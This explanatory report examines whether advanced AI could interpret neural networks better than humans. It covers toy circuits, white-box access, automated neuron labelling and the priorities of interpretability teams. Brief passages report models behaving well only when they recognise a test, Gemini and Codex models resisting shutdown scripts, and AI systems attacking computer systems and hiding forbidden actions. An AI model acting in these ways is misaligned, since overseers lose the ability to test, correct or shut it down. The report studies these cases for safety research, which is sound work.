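# Would a superhuman AI find neural networks easier or harder to understand than humans do?

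## What the question asks and what counts as understanding a network

Interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. Human researchers built the field, and AI systems now help them. OpenAI and Anthropic were already using language models to examine the insides of other models before late 2025, according to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* (2026). If AI systems come to surpass people at most intellectual work, they may take over this task as well. Researchers disagree about whether such an AI would find the task easier than people do, partly because they have different tasks in mind. In this report, the *target network* is the network under study, and the *interpreter* is the person or AI trying to understand it.

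### What a trained network contains

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. It takes in a text or a picture as numbers, multiplies those numbers by others, adds up the products, and passes the sums on to the next round of multiplying. The multipliers are the *weights*, and training sets them without anyone choosing their values. Training starts from random weights, measures how wrong the outputs are on many examples, and shifts every weight a little in whatever direction reduces the error. The numbers the network computes along the way are its *activations*, which differ from input to input. A *neuron* is a single unit whose activation is one number; it "fires" when that number is well above zero. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers need to design only the training process, and that they almost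 never understand the mechanisms it produces.

The smallest networks that researchers study fit on one line. In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a group that works on the theory of making AI safe, released a collection of them. The networks in ARC's *AlgZoo* have between 8 and 1,408 weights. One family learns to find the position of the second-largest number in a list, and its simplest case, according to 4o4 AI's *AlgZoo*, a summary of ARC's post, has ten weights. In a list of two, the second-largest number is just the smaller one. Ten weights that do the job are easy to work out by hand, though ARC's trained network need not have these values:

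1, −1; −1, 1, 1, −1; 1, 0, 0, 1

The network has two neurons, A and B. When the first number arrives, the first two weights multiply it, so that A receives the number itself and B receives its negative. If a neuron's input is negative, its activation is zero. When the second number arrives, the middle four weights add in the old activations, so that A receives the second number, minus the old A, plus the old B, and B receives the negative of that total. The last four weights make A's activation the score for "first" and B's the score for "second", and the answer is whichever has the higher score.

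| Input | A and B after the first number | A and B after the second number | Position of the smaller number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, then 5 | 3 and 0 | 2 and 0 | first |
| 5, then 3 | 5 and 0 | 0 and 2 | second |
| −2, then −7 | 0 and 2 | 0 and 5 | second |
| 4, then 4 | 4 and 0 | 0 and 0 | no answer |

Anyone who has the ten weights can rerun the network exactly on any input, but nothing in the list resembles the idea "smaller". To find that idea, an interpreter has to notice that A and B together store the first number (A minus B gives it back, whatever its sign) and that the next step compares it with the second. The interpreter also has to notice that A's meaning changes. After the network reads the first number, A holds that number, if positive, and after it reads the second, A holds the amount by which the second exceeds the first.

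A large language model has billions of weights and may use methods a person would not think of. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. A person might add and carry, but the network learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves. Researchers understood this method only in retrospect.

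Early work studied neurons one by one because they looked like the natural parts of a network. Sharkey and colleagues recount how researchers then found that single neurons respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore now look for *features*, which are patterns of activation, usually across many neurons, that represent something such as a topic or a grammatical role. *Superposition* is the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by overlapping them.

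For example, two neurons can represent three features if their activations can be negative as well as positive. On a graph with one neuron's activation on each axis, each feature is a direction from the origin, and the three directions are 120 degrees apart. When one feature is active at strength 1, the reading along its own direction is 1 and the reading along each of the others is −½, which a cut-off at zero removes. The three features can therefore be read accurately as long as only one is active at a time. If two are active at strength 1, each reads ½ instead of 1 because they interfere with each other.

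To undo this overlap, researchers train a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites the target network's activations as a longer list of features, with only a few active at once. In the case just described, it would turn two activations back into three features. The June issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), informal notes from the company's interpretability team, still describes sparse autoencoders as a valuable tool. A *circuit* is a set of connected neurons or features that carry out an identifiable computation. In the ten-weight network, A, B and the four weights that feed their old activations back in form a circuit for comparing two numbers. *Ablation* is switching off part of a network to see what changes. If A is held at zero throughout, the input "3, then 5" leaves both scores at zero, so the network no longer gives an answer.

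### Four standards of understanding

Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decision-making as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to achieve other practical goals with it. This definition is broad, and people who claim to understand part of a network may mean any of four things. An example with only ten weights is enough to distinguish them.

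The least demanding kind of understanding is labelling a part. An interpreter looks at A at the end of a few runs, sees that it fires on "3, then 5" but not on "5, then 3", and labels it "the first number is smaller". Jan Leike, who then co-led a team at OpenAI working on the control of superhuman AI, gave Daniel Filan a larger example in *Superalignment with Jan Leike* in 2023. He described a neuron in a language model that fired on text about Canada, and called this only a correlation. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* makes the same complaint about features. If a model's activations lie close to the "cat" direction, the model is probably representing cats, but this reveals very little about how it would answer a difficult question in veterinary medicine.

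Predicting when the part fires is a harder test, because the interpreter has to make predictions about inputs nobody has tried yet. Leike proposed testing the Canada neuron this way, by writing new passages about Canada, writing others on subjects that only sound related, and editing a passage to check that the neuron turns off. Filan recalled research on neurons that fired on one specific thing in Wikipedia text but on a variety of other things elsewhere. The label on neuron A also fails this test, because A fires after the first number whenever that number is positive, before there is a second number to compare it with.

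An interpreter who has corrected the label and can predict A perfectly still has to trace the cause of a behaviour to learn what A's firing *does*. If A only signalled that the first number is smaller, switching it off would cause errors only when that is true. An interpreter who switches A off at the last step sees this result. But holding A at zero for the whole run also causes an error on "5, then 3", because A was storing the 5 that B needed for its comparison. Both experiments are sound, but it takes both to reveal A's double role. In large models, too, knowing what a feature responds to does not establish what it controls. In the May 2026 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Kauvar and Turner use a feature's downstream connections to predict whether it will steer a model's behaviour.

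The most demanding standard is a complete account that rules out surprises. For the ten-weight network, this account is short. A ends at the second number minus the first, or at zero if that is negative, and B ends at the first minus the second, likewise with a minimum of zero. The network therefore picks the smaller number from every pair unless the two are equal, in which case it gives no answer. Testing could easily miss that exception, because random decimals are almost never equal and a million random trials might well turn up no failures.

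ARC aims at something like this. It sees an explanation of a network as a way to estimate the network's loss (its average error) from its mechanism, instead of from trial runs as usual. This standard is hard to meet even for very small networks. The largest network that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 weights, according to 4o4 AI's summary. For a related network with 432 weights, ARC would consider it a major breakthrough if an estimate from the mechanism just matched the accuracy of random sampling. ARC thinks that understanding networks of a few hundred weights will probably have to become "pretty easy" before anyone fully understands a language model with billions.

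Interpretability researchers disagree on which standard to pursue. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, compares the goal to a very precise MRI scan that would "fully reveal the inner workings of an AI model". One speaker in *Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss Interpretability* dismisses after-the-fact stories about a part that "kind of correlates with dogs" and wants to find the network's actual algorithm, which may be one that no person has seen before. Neel Nanda, who runs an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, explains in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* why the team has turned to a more pragmatic approach and to tasks that researchers can test on today's models.

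Whether an AI finds a network easier to understand than humans do depends on what counts as understanding it. The *workload* is the amount of work needed to explain a target network to a stated standard. If the goal is to label neurons, an AI that can inspect and label one in a thousandth of a second has a far easier time than any human team. The same AI may be no closer to a complete account of ARC's 432-weight network, where people have had all the weights from the start but have lacked a method. Speed helps an interpreter apply a method, but it helps much less with finding one if that takes an idea nobody has had.

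In the LessWrong exchange *How optimistic should we be about AI figuring out how to…*, the questioner supposes that a not very powerful AI could become good at interpreting networks if people rated its explanations for how easy they are to understand. A respondent answers that the difficulty depends on "how high your standards are", and that it grows if the explanations have to hold in strange new situations, if people can't check them, or if the target network is an AI trying to hide its motives. I think neuron A alone is enough to favor the respondent's view, because the label "the first number is smaller" is very easy to understand but wrong about half of what A does.

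### Three comparisons

The answer also depends on which network the AI is studying. If a superhuman AI and a team of people study the same fixed network, such as a language model from 2023, they face the same workload, so a harder task doesn't offset any advantage the AI has in speed, memory or insight. An AI that is better than people at research in general would probably be better at this kind of research too.

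If the AI instead examines a network as capable as itself, perhaps a copy, its skill as an interpreter has grown, but the network is also more capable and may be harder to explain. Humans are not an encouraging precedent, because nobody has a mechanistic understanding of how people produce text either, as Sharkey and colleagues note.

An AI checking a more capable successor is in an even worse position, because it is the weaker party, as people would be when checking a superhuman AI. How much worse depends on how much more capable the successor is and how fast the work of understanding a network grows with the network's capability. An AI might be able to explain every network people have ever trained and still be unable to vouch for the one it is about to train.

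### Who asks, and what they answer

Some people ask because they hope to hand the work over to AI. Alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend, may need more research than people can do in time. According to the publication Transformer, AI companies expect to give much of that research to AI. Leike's plan at OpenAI was to first build a roughly human-level automated researcher, whose tasks would include interpretability. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued for the same general approach in 2025, and remarked in passing that AIs that had escaped human control would probably have to solve the alignment problem for themselves.

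Other writers start from that remark and ask whether a powerful AI could check its own values or those of its successors. *AGI systems & humans will both need to solve the alignment problem*, a forum post from February 2023, argues that an AI that has goals and wants to become more capable has a reason to make sure the improved version keeps those goals, and that this could be hard to do. One commenter expected it to be substantially easier for the AI than for people, reasoning that any two minds produced by machine learning are likely to resemble each other more than either resembles a human mind.

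Three positions have emerged:

- Easier: joshc (2025), in *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, suggests that an AI might find AI minds easier to interpret because they might "think" in the same language, and the 2023 post *AGI-Automated Interpretability is Suicide* predicts, with alarm, an AI that understands itself better than people do and rewrites itself as readable code.
- No easier: Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that an AI would face roughly the same obstacles with its successors as people face with AI.
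- Harder: *Interpretability will fail* holds that networks which optimise themselves will become more of a black box, at a cost to interpreters that grows unfavourably with complexity, though one reply there expects such networks to be more interpretable if anyone makes the effort.

joshc and Salib are further apart in their conclusions than in their premises. joshc has in mind a successor that is only slightly more capable than the AI examining it, and counts on each generation to repeat the step. Salib has in mind an AI that learned to value bending metal into paper clips, and whose successor might come to value casting them. To pass on its own goal, the older AI would first have to "fully interpret" it, and the goal lies scattered across billions of weights. That is the most demanding of the four standards, and joshc's argument does not obviously need it.

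Salib is surely right that an AI would face the same kind of obstacle as people do. Salib infers that the difficulty would also be about the same, but this argument is weak, because the same obstacle can be harder for one interpreter than for another. The inference needs some reason to think that an AI's advantages as an interpreter would help little against the obstacle, and Salib doesn't give one.

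## What full access to a network gives humans and AI alike

The reason that Salib's argument lacks might lie in how much people can already see. The resulting *parity argument* has three steps:

1. Researchers who have a network's files can read every weight and record every activation. They can rerun an input exactly, provided they keep any random choices fixed, and they can change any part of the network to see what happens.
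2. An AI that studies the same network gets the same files. The weights and the input fix everything the network computes, so there is no hidden data about the computation for the AI to find.
3. If the AI still finds the network easier to understand, its advantage must come from how it processes the data: from speed, memory, better experiments or better ideas.

This falls short of Salib's conclusion, which also requires that better processing would make little difference.

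Researchers call the ability to read and change weights and activations *white-box access*, as opposed to seeing only inputs and outputs. It also lets an interpreter compute gradients, the rates at which an output changes when one of the numbers used to compute it changes slightly. In the ten-weight network from the previous section, the input "3, then 5" gives "first" a score of 2. The weight of −1 that carries A's old activation back into A multiplies an activation of 3, so raising that weight by 0.1 raises the score by 0.3. Standard software calculates the gradients for all ten weights in one backward sweep through the network, and can do the same for networks with billions of weights.

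Even so, an interpreter can see a weight without knowing whether it matters. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) discusses connections that look important but do nothing useful. Because features overlap, a large weight can connect two features that never interact on real text. Anthropic's researchers had already seen many such connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models. These connections went unused across millions of words and word fragments because the two features were never active together.

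### What neuroscientists lack

Neuroscientists would envy this access.

| | Artificial network | Living brain |
|---|---|---|
| Connections | A file holds every weight | Detailed wiring maps require slicing up a dead brain, and show the strength of connections only roughly |
| Activity | Software records every activation | Electrodes and microscopes catch a small fraction of the neurons in a mammal's brain |
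| Repetition | The same input gives the same activations | The brain never returns to exactly the same state |
| Changes | An interpreter can alter one number and then restore it | Surgical damage is permanent, and stimulation is hard to confine to chosen cells |
| Gradients | One backward sweep gives them all | Nobody knows how to measure them |

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei urges neuroscientists to join interpretability because data is so much easier to collect from artificial networks than from brains. Yet in *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that neuroscientists know more about the brains of AI researchers than those researchers know about their AIs. They grant that neuroscience is much older and has had far more funding, but also take the contrast as a sign that interpretability is hard.

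It is difficult to compare how well people understand brains and neural networks. Neuroscientists know a great deal about what regions of the brain do, but they still cannot explain how a person produces text, which is what people most want explained in a language model. In 1986, John White and colleagues published a map of the wiring of the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, and biologists still cannot derive the worm's behaviour from it. Missing data may be the reason, since the map omits how strongly each connection acts.

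### A chip with nothing hidden

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording studied a computer chip as if it were a brain, with no data missing. The chip was the MOS 6502, a processor used in early Apple, Atari and Commodore machines. Hobbyists had already built a simulation of it from photographs, which gave Jonas and Kording the complete wiring of its about 3,500 transistors (tiny electrical switches) and the state of every one at every moment. They ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall on the simulation and treated each game as one of the chip's behaviours.

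They also knew what a good answer would look like, because engineers had designed the chip. Transistors form logic gates, gates form larger parts such as adders and small stores of memory, and those parts carry out a program's instructions. They asked whether neuroscientists' standard methods would recover any of this.

One method was ablation, which meant disabling the chip's transistors one at a time to see which games still started. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Some of the few hundred left stopped only one game. Such a transistor performs some simple piece of logic that the game happens to need, so it would be a mistake to call it a "Donkey Kong transistor", and there is little reason to expect the same pattern in a fourth game.

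Other methods did no better. Some transistors switched in step with the brightness of the last pixel drawn, though their connection to brightness was very indirect. Reducing the whole recording to a few patterns recovered the chip's clock and the signal that controls memory reads and writes. These signals are real, but they don't explain how the chip computes anything. Jonas and Kording concluded that current methods might fail to produce an understanding of brains "regardless of the amount of data".

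A chip is arguably a poor stand-in for a brain. Its transistors are either on or off, and a single one may be indispensable, whereas neuroscientists built many of their methods for signals spread over many noisy cells. Jonas and Kording acknowledged such differences but thought a method should work on a simple, known system before anyone trusts it on an unknown one. A trained network can be inspected as completely as a chip, but like a brain it has no blueprint.

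A more damaging objection is that Jonas and Kording made little use of their access. They watched the chip run three games, but did not write small programs for it, such as one that adds 2 and 3 and another that adds 2 and 4, and compare what changed. People who study neural networks routinely choose which inputs to give them.

Other people have understood the chip. In 2013 the engineer Ken Shirriff explained its overflow flag, which signals that a sum is too large, by tracing the transistors in photographs. Shirriff had no more data than Jonas and Kording did, but knew what logic gates were and looked for them. Jonas and Kording's study is therefore good evidence that an interpreter with complete data but unsuitable methods can fail to understand a system, but it gives no reason to expect that an interpreter with better methods would fail too.

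### Two teams change their priorities

Neural networks don't come with their concepts labelled, so researchers have had to find them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces this work back to the 1980s, when Geoffrey Hinton showed that networks can spread concepts over many neurons. Researchers began breaking networks down into features and circuits in about 2020, and by mid-2024 they had applied sparse autoencoders to models with billions of weights. Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. If the total for Sonnet is a billion, those features make up about 3 percent of it.

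Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (1 December 2025) that it had given up the aim of complete reverse engineering, partly because progress, including its own, had been disappointing. Sparse autoencoders never reproduce a network's activations exactly, and the team saw no sign that the error would go away, since larger autoencoders kept finding new concepts that smaller ones had missed. Ablation gave unclear results because other parts of a network often compensate for the part that is switched off. Models had also begun to work through long tasks with outside tools, which made the algorithms behind their behaviour much more complicated.

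The team's other reasons were that models had become capable enough to show behaviour that safety researchers had only theorised about, and that explaining it did not seem to require complete understanding. The team's main example comes from Anthropic, whose tests had found no misaligned behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had become good at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. Anthropic's researchers recorded its activations on a prompt about being tested and on one about talking to a real user, then calculated the difference. When they subtracted this difference from the model's activations during the tests, misaligned behaviour appeared at a rate of about 8 percent.

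Nanda argues in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that years of work towards near-complete understanding contributed nothing to this result. The subtraction might have caused some of the bad behaviour instead of uncovering it, which Google DeepMind's team considers unlikely but worth checking. If the team is right, white-box access let people change what a network did long before they could explain it.

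The team made this decision partly because it wants its work to produce useful results within about ten years. It gives particular weight to the possibility that AI will match people at most intellectual work within two to five years. It does not rule out that complete reverse engineering could succeed with more time and money, and it wants some researchers to keep pursuing it. One critic, replying to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, doubts that anyone makes great discoveries by limiting themselves to such short timelines, and asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin considering only plans that would work within a decade.

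Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team had mainly aimed to understand the mechanisms of networks fully, but over the past year had moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey first cites demand for the team's skills. AI systems, including Claude, had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators needed to know what the models were "thinking" at the time. Models were also doing more of their reasoning without writing it out. These reasons are not evidence that full understanding is out of reach. Amodei's stated goal for 2027, that interpretability should "reliably detect most model problems", did not require full understanding.

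Google DeepMind's disappointment is better evidence, but it is consistent with either answer. Its team suspects that networks combine some legible structure, which accounts for the main factors in their behaviour, with a long tail of messy rules of thumb. Researchers have had some success with the legible part but have made little progress on the rest. If the tail is merely long, an AI with more patience than any human team might work through it. But if it consists of thousands of unrelated exceptions, an AI could list them all and still have no explanation simpler than the network itself.

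Some of the trouble may also have come from misreading. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire helped persuade the field that networks tangle unrelated concepts together. One famous piece of evidence was a circuit he and Chris Olah found in 2019, in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. They took this to mean that the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now reports in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that no later neuron recovers it, and the data that could have corrected the mistake was available all along.

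Cammarata claims more broadly that most neurons are legible. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable, even on its most generous measure. From preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, a newer model with 32 billion weights, Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of neurons have one main job, when positive and negative activations are counted separately. These figures come from different models and different measures, and naming a neuron's main job is closer to labelling it than to explaining it completely. Still, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that single neurons generally detect harmful text better than keyword searches do, though usually less well than classifiers trained for the job. If Cammarata is even half right, networks seemed hard to understand partly because the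 tools were weak.

Interpretability has also been a small field. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that in early 2025 it had about a thousandth as many people as work on making AI more capable, and a ten-thousandth of the money. A few years of research on that scale cannot show how hard neural networks would be to understand for an interpreter able to do far more work.

### Unequal access

Few people have the access that the parity argument assumes. Companies keep the weights of many of their best models secret, so outsiders study models whose weights anyone can download and have to guess whether their findings apply to the secret ones. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) regrets that the recent work on neurons has this limitation.

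Even leading laboratories lack full access to their rivals' models. A Google DeepMind team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script meant to shut it down. White-box methods required a lot of resources on so large a model, so the researchers first read its written reasoning, which was confused about whether to finish the maths problems it had been given or allow the shutdown. When they told the model that shutdown came first, it always complied. Another group found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even after this instruction. The DeepMind team could only speculate about the cause, because those models are closed.

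Recording a model's activity can take more storage than one might expect. If a model has 100 layers and each passes 10,000 numbers to the next for every word the model reads, that makes a million numbers per word. At two bytes each, the numbers for a million words fill two terabytes, not counting anything that happens inside the layers.

An AI may face these barriers too. A chatbot receives text and can't read its own weights just because it is made of them, as a person can't count their own neurons. Somebody has to supply the files and the computers. An AI working inside a company may therefore have far better access than a university researcher, while the same AI working for a member of the public may have none. If an AI succeeds because its employer gave it a thousand times the usual computing budget, a human team would have benefited from that budget too. The parity argument applies to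 humans and AIs with the same permissions and machines.

### The same data in different hands

Humans and AI can have equal access to a network without finding it equally hard to understand, so Salib's conclusion does not follow from equal access. If two people receive the same letter in Hungarian and only one reads Hungarian, the other has much more work to do. An AI might be the one who knows the language. Raw activations are opaque to people, but in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a network to put its activations into words.

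An advantage in processing can also come from an idea, which is easier to share. Asked to split 8,051 into two factors, most people would start trying small numbers. Someone who notices that it is 8,100 minus 49, or 90² − 7², can write down 83 × 97 at once and explain the trick to everyone else in a sentence. If an AI's advantage were an idea like this, as the logic gate is for chips, it would soon make networks easier for people to understand too. Fluency is harder to share, since someone who cannot read Hungarian can ask for a translation but has to trust the translator or find some indirect way to check.

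The parity argument shows that access alone wouldn't let an AI understand networks, since people have had the same access for years. But it leaves open how much more a better interpreter could learn from that access. Salib is right only if the field's slow progress comes mainly from an obstacle that no interpreter could overcome. Among the problems Google DeepMind describes, the error that sparse autoencoders leave behind is the best candidate for such an obstacle, but if Cammarata is right, even that may be a fault of the tool.

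## Speed and scale: describing every part of a network

Speed should help most with labelling, the least demanding of the four standards. An interpreter can describe each neuron separately, so the work can be split across as many machines as the budget allows. Language models have labelled neurons since 2023, and researchers can grade the labels.

### How a language model describes a neuron

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) set out the usual method in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, the product of a project at OpenAI. It treats every neuron in the same way:

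1. Run 50,000 passages of text through the target network, record the neuron's activation on each word, and keep the 20 passages on which it fires most strongly.
2. Show those passages and activations to a language model, and ask for a short explanation of what the neuron fires on.
3. Give only the explanation to a second language model, and have it predict the neuron's activation on each word of some test passages.
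4. Score the explanation by how well the predictions match the real activations.

The score is usually a correlation, as Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, explain. If *a* is the real activation on a word, *s* is the simulated one, and a bar marks an average over all the words, then

score = Σ(a − ā)(s − s̄) / √( Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(s − s̄)² )

A score of 1 means that the two rise and fall exactly in step, and a score near 0 means that they are unrelated. Suppose that a neuron somewhat like Leike's Canada neuron reads a six-word sentence, and that two rival explanations lead to these (invented) predictions:

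| | She | moved | from | Toronto | to | Paris | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 4 | |
| Predicted from "Canadian places" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0.88 |
| Predicted from "cities" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0.93 |

The explanation "Canadian places" scores 36/√(56 × 30), or 0.88, even though it misses the neuron's response to Paris. "Cities" scores higher, though it might turn out to be wrong when tested on a sentence about London. Predicting 6 where the neuron reached 8 doesn't lower either score, because correlation compares only the pattern of highs and lows.

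A stricter test feeds the simulated activations back into the network in place of the real ones, which shifts the network's predictions for the next word by D₁. Replacing the neuron's activation with its average value, which uses no information about when the neuron fires, shifts them by D₂. The *ablation score* is 1 − D₁/D₂. If the average shifts the predictions by 0.10 and the simulation by 0.04, the explanation scores 0.6. This test takes a lot of computation, so Bills and colleagues mostly relied on correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

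They also worried that an explanation might score well by using a code that makes sense only to language models, so they checked that people preferred the high-scoring explanations. An AI studying a network for its own purposes could skip that check.

### GPT-4 explains GPT-2

In 2023, OpenAI used GPT-4, then its best model, to explain the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion weights. GPT-4 explained all 307,200 neurons, according to OpenAI's summary of the paper *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. Just over 1,000 explanations, about one in 300, scored 0.8 or more, and most of those neurons were not very interesting. The vast majority of explanations scored poorly. The average in layer 10, one of 48 layers, was 0.147, even though half the test passages were ones on which the neuron was known to fire strongly.

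OpenAI reported that human explanations were still better than GPT-4's, so GPT-4's only advantage at this point was the number of explanations it could produce. Scores rose slowly with stronger explainers and fell sharply with larger target networks. OpenAI suggested that the later layers of large models might be harder to explain. GPT-4 may have had about a thousand times as many weights as GPT-2 XL (outside estimates put GPT-4 near 1.75 trillion), but the smaller network was still not easy for it to describe.

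The low scores were partly due to the method. Scores rose when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its explanation based on how the neuron responded to them. They also rose when the researchers trained target networks with a different activation function, the rule that turns a neuron's input into its activation.

The researchers also got higher scores by explaining directions instead of individual neurons. They started from a random direction in layer 10, had GPT-4 explain it, and used gradients to adjust the direction to fit the explanation better. After several rounds, the directions scored 0.718 on average, higher than about 98.5 percent of neurons. This is less impressive than it looks, because the procedure searches for directions that are easy to describe, and the network may make little use of them.

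Even explanations with high scores were often wrong. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang and colleagues treated each of GPT-4's explanations as a claim that a neuron fires on all texts about a certain concept and on no others. Even for the most confident explanations, about a third of the predicted firings did not happen (a precision of 0.64). They also tested whether changing the neuron changed what the model did with the concept, and found little or no effect.

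Atkinson and Feucht add that many of the best-scoring explanations were extremely vague, and mention a proposal to write explanations in a programming language instead of English. A program's predictions are at least unambiguous, whereas readers of a phrase such as "words related to travel" have to decide for themselves whether "passport" counts.

Machine-written descriptions later overtook human ones on some measures. Atkinson and Feucht describe a related method called SASC, which collects the short phrases that excite part of a network, has a language model summarise them, and then generates new text from the summary to see whether that part responds. In artificial test cases with known answers, SASC recovered the right description 88 percent of the time, falling to about 67 percent when its developers added a lot of noise or restricted the text it could draw on. On features from BERT,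 an older language model, its descriptions scored higher than human ones, at least by SASC's own measure. By 2024, machine-written descriptions of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B also scored slightly higher than human ones on an automated measure, 0.61 against 0.55.

### Agents describe a model from 2026

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report much better results in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. The article is a companion to Cammarata's essay, and Cammarata is also one of the article's authors. The team used research agents that ran experiments on each neuron before describing it, instead of asking a model for a single guess.

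Their target was Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model with 35 billion weights. It is a *mixture of experts*, meaning each layer has many small groups of neurons, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them to run on each word. Each layer also has a shared expert that runs on every word.

Tigges and colleagues first tested how many neurons matter at once. For each word, they set the weakest 92.2 percent of expert-neuron activations to zero, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9 percent. If the loss started at 2, for example, the model would typically give the correct next word a probability of about 13.5 percent, and a 2.9 percent rise would lower this to about 12.8 percent. If the weak activations contribute so little, someone explaining how the model handled a word can start with a much shorter list of neurons.

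The 92.2 percent is a share of activations, though, and the set of weak neurons changes with every word. A neuron that does nothing on "Toronto" may be essential on "enzyme", so an interpreter still has to describe nearly all the neurons. The average loss can also hide a large increase on a small part of the text. If the loss were unchanged on 99 percent of the text and almost quadrupled on the remaining 1 percent, the average would rise by only about 2.9 percent.

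The figure also excludes some of the neurons. inneratom-ai (2026) points out in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* that Tigges and colleagues kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's chosen experts but kept all of the shared expert's neurons. Counting the shared expert, the model kept about 18 percent of its active neurons. If all the active neurons are ranked together, the model needs 12 percent of them to stay within the same rise in loss. That is still a small minority, so the correction mainly changes the size of the result.

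Next, Tigges and colleagues traced what drives each neuron and what later parts of the network do with its output, and sorted each neuron's firings into *modes*, or distinct jobs. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that mattered far more than the others. But some have rare modes, such as a neuron for Colorado that also has a "Tornado" mode. The description "Colorado" would pass almost any test on ordinary text but fail on text that triggers the "Tornado" mode.

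They then tested the agents' descriptions in three ways. In the first, a judge model read a description and predicted whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. It was right 95 percent of the time when the alternative was random text, but that is an easy test. If a neuron fires only on Toronto and its description is "Canada", the judge will still do very well, because few random passages mention Canada. Leike's test of writing passages on closely related subjects would catch the mistake.

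An accuracy of 95 percent is also less useful than it sounds when a neuron rarely fires. Suppose a neuron fires in one passage out of 1,000, and the judge is wrong 5 percent of the time, whether or not the neuron fires. Among 1,000 passages, the judge will correctly flag about one and wrongly flag about 50. Anyone who used such descriptions to search a large body of text for a dangerous feature would spend nearly all their time on false alarms.

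The second test resembles the ablation score. Switching a neuron off damages the network's predictions, and replacing its activations with simulated ones repairs some of the damage. The judge simulated the activations word by word from the descriptions alone, which repaired 73 percent of the damage that could be repaired. This test gives better evidence than the first, because a description that fits the text but is wrong about when the neuron matters to the network will not repair much.

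The 73 percent is a share only of the damage that could be repaired. If switching a neuron off did 10 units of damage and at most 8 could be repaired, 73 percent would be about 5.8 units. The result also covers only strong activations, though Tigges and colleagues argue that most of a neuron's influence comes from these, mainly in the top and bottom 3 percent of its range. Each simulation replaces just one neuron. If an interpreter replaced thousands at once, small errors that the network tolerates individually could add up.

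In the third test, the judge used the descriptions to write new text, which made the neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion words and word fragments. A description that only happened to fit the collected examples would be unlikely to produce such text. The result shows that the descriptions capture what makes a neuron fire most strongly, though they could still miss weaker or rarer responses.

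All of these results depend on which texts the researchers chose. testingthewaters asks how well the descriptions would work on gibberish, on attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules, and on made-up patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. These are reasonable questions, since the texts that matter most for safety may be the least like those the researchers chose.

A description of when a neuron fires can also be right and still leave out what the neuron does. OpenAI gave the example of a neuron that fires on full stops, which might make the network capitalise the next word or might count sentences. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found a real case in Llama-3.1-8B. One neuron makes the model more likely to output "John" when the subject is the password-cracking program John the Ripper or the author of the fourth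 Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention John, but the neuron's output shows what the two triggers have in common.

The 95 percent from 2026 and the 0.147 from 2023 can't be compared directly, because one is accuracy against random text and the other is a correlation, and the target networks have different designs. Still, automated descriptions have improved from mostly poor to useful for many neurons, on a model with more than 20 times as many weights as GPT-2 XL. So the fall in scores that Bills and colleagues saw in larger networks was not inevitable.

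### How much labour this saves

Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open model, has 442,368 neurons. If a person took ten minutes to read the passages for one neuron, write a description and check it, the whole model would take 73,728 hours. At 1,800 working hours a year, that is 41 years for one person or about four years for a team of ten. A model with a hundred times as many neurons would take the same team about 400 years.

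Five thousand agents working in parallel would finish describing the neurons in Qwen3-8B in less than 15 hours, even if each was no faster than the person. If each needed only a minute per neuron, they would finish in an hour and a half. They would need a lot of computing power, since OpenAI called even its much simpler procedure "quite compute intensive".

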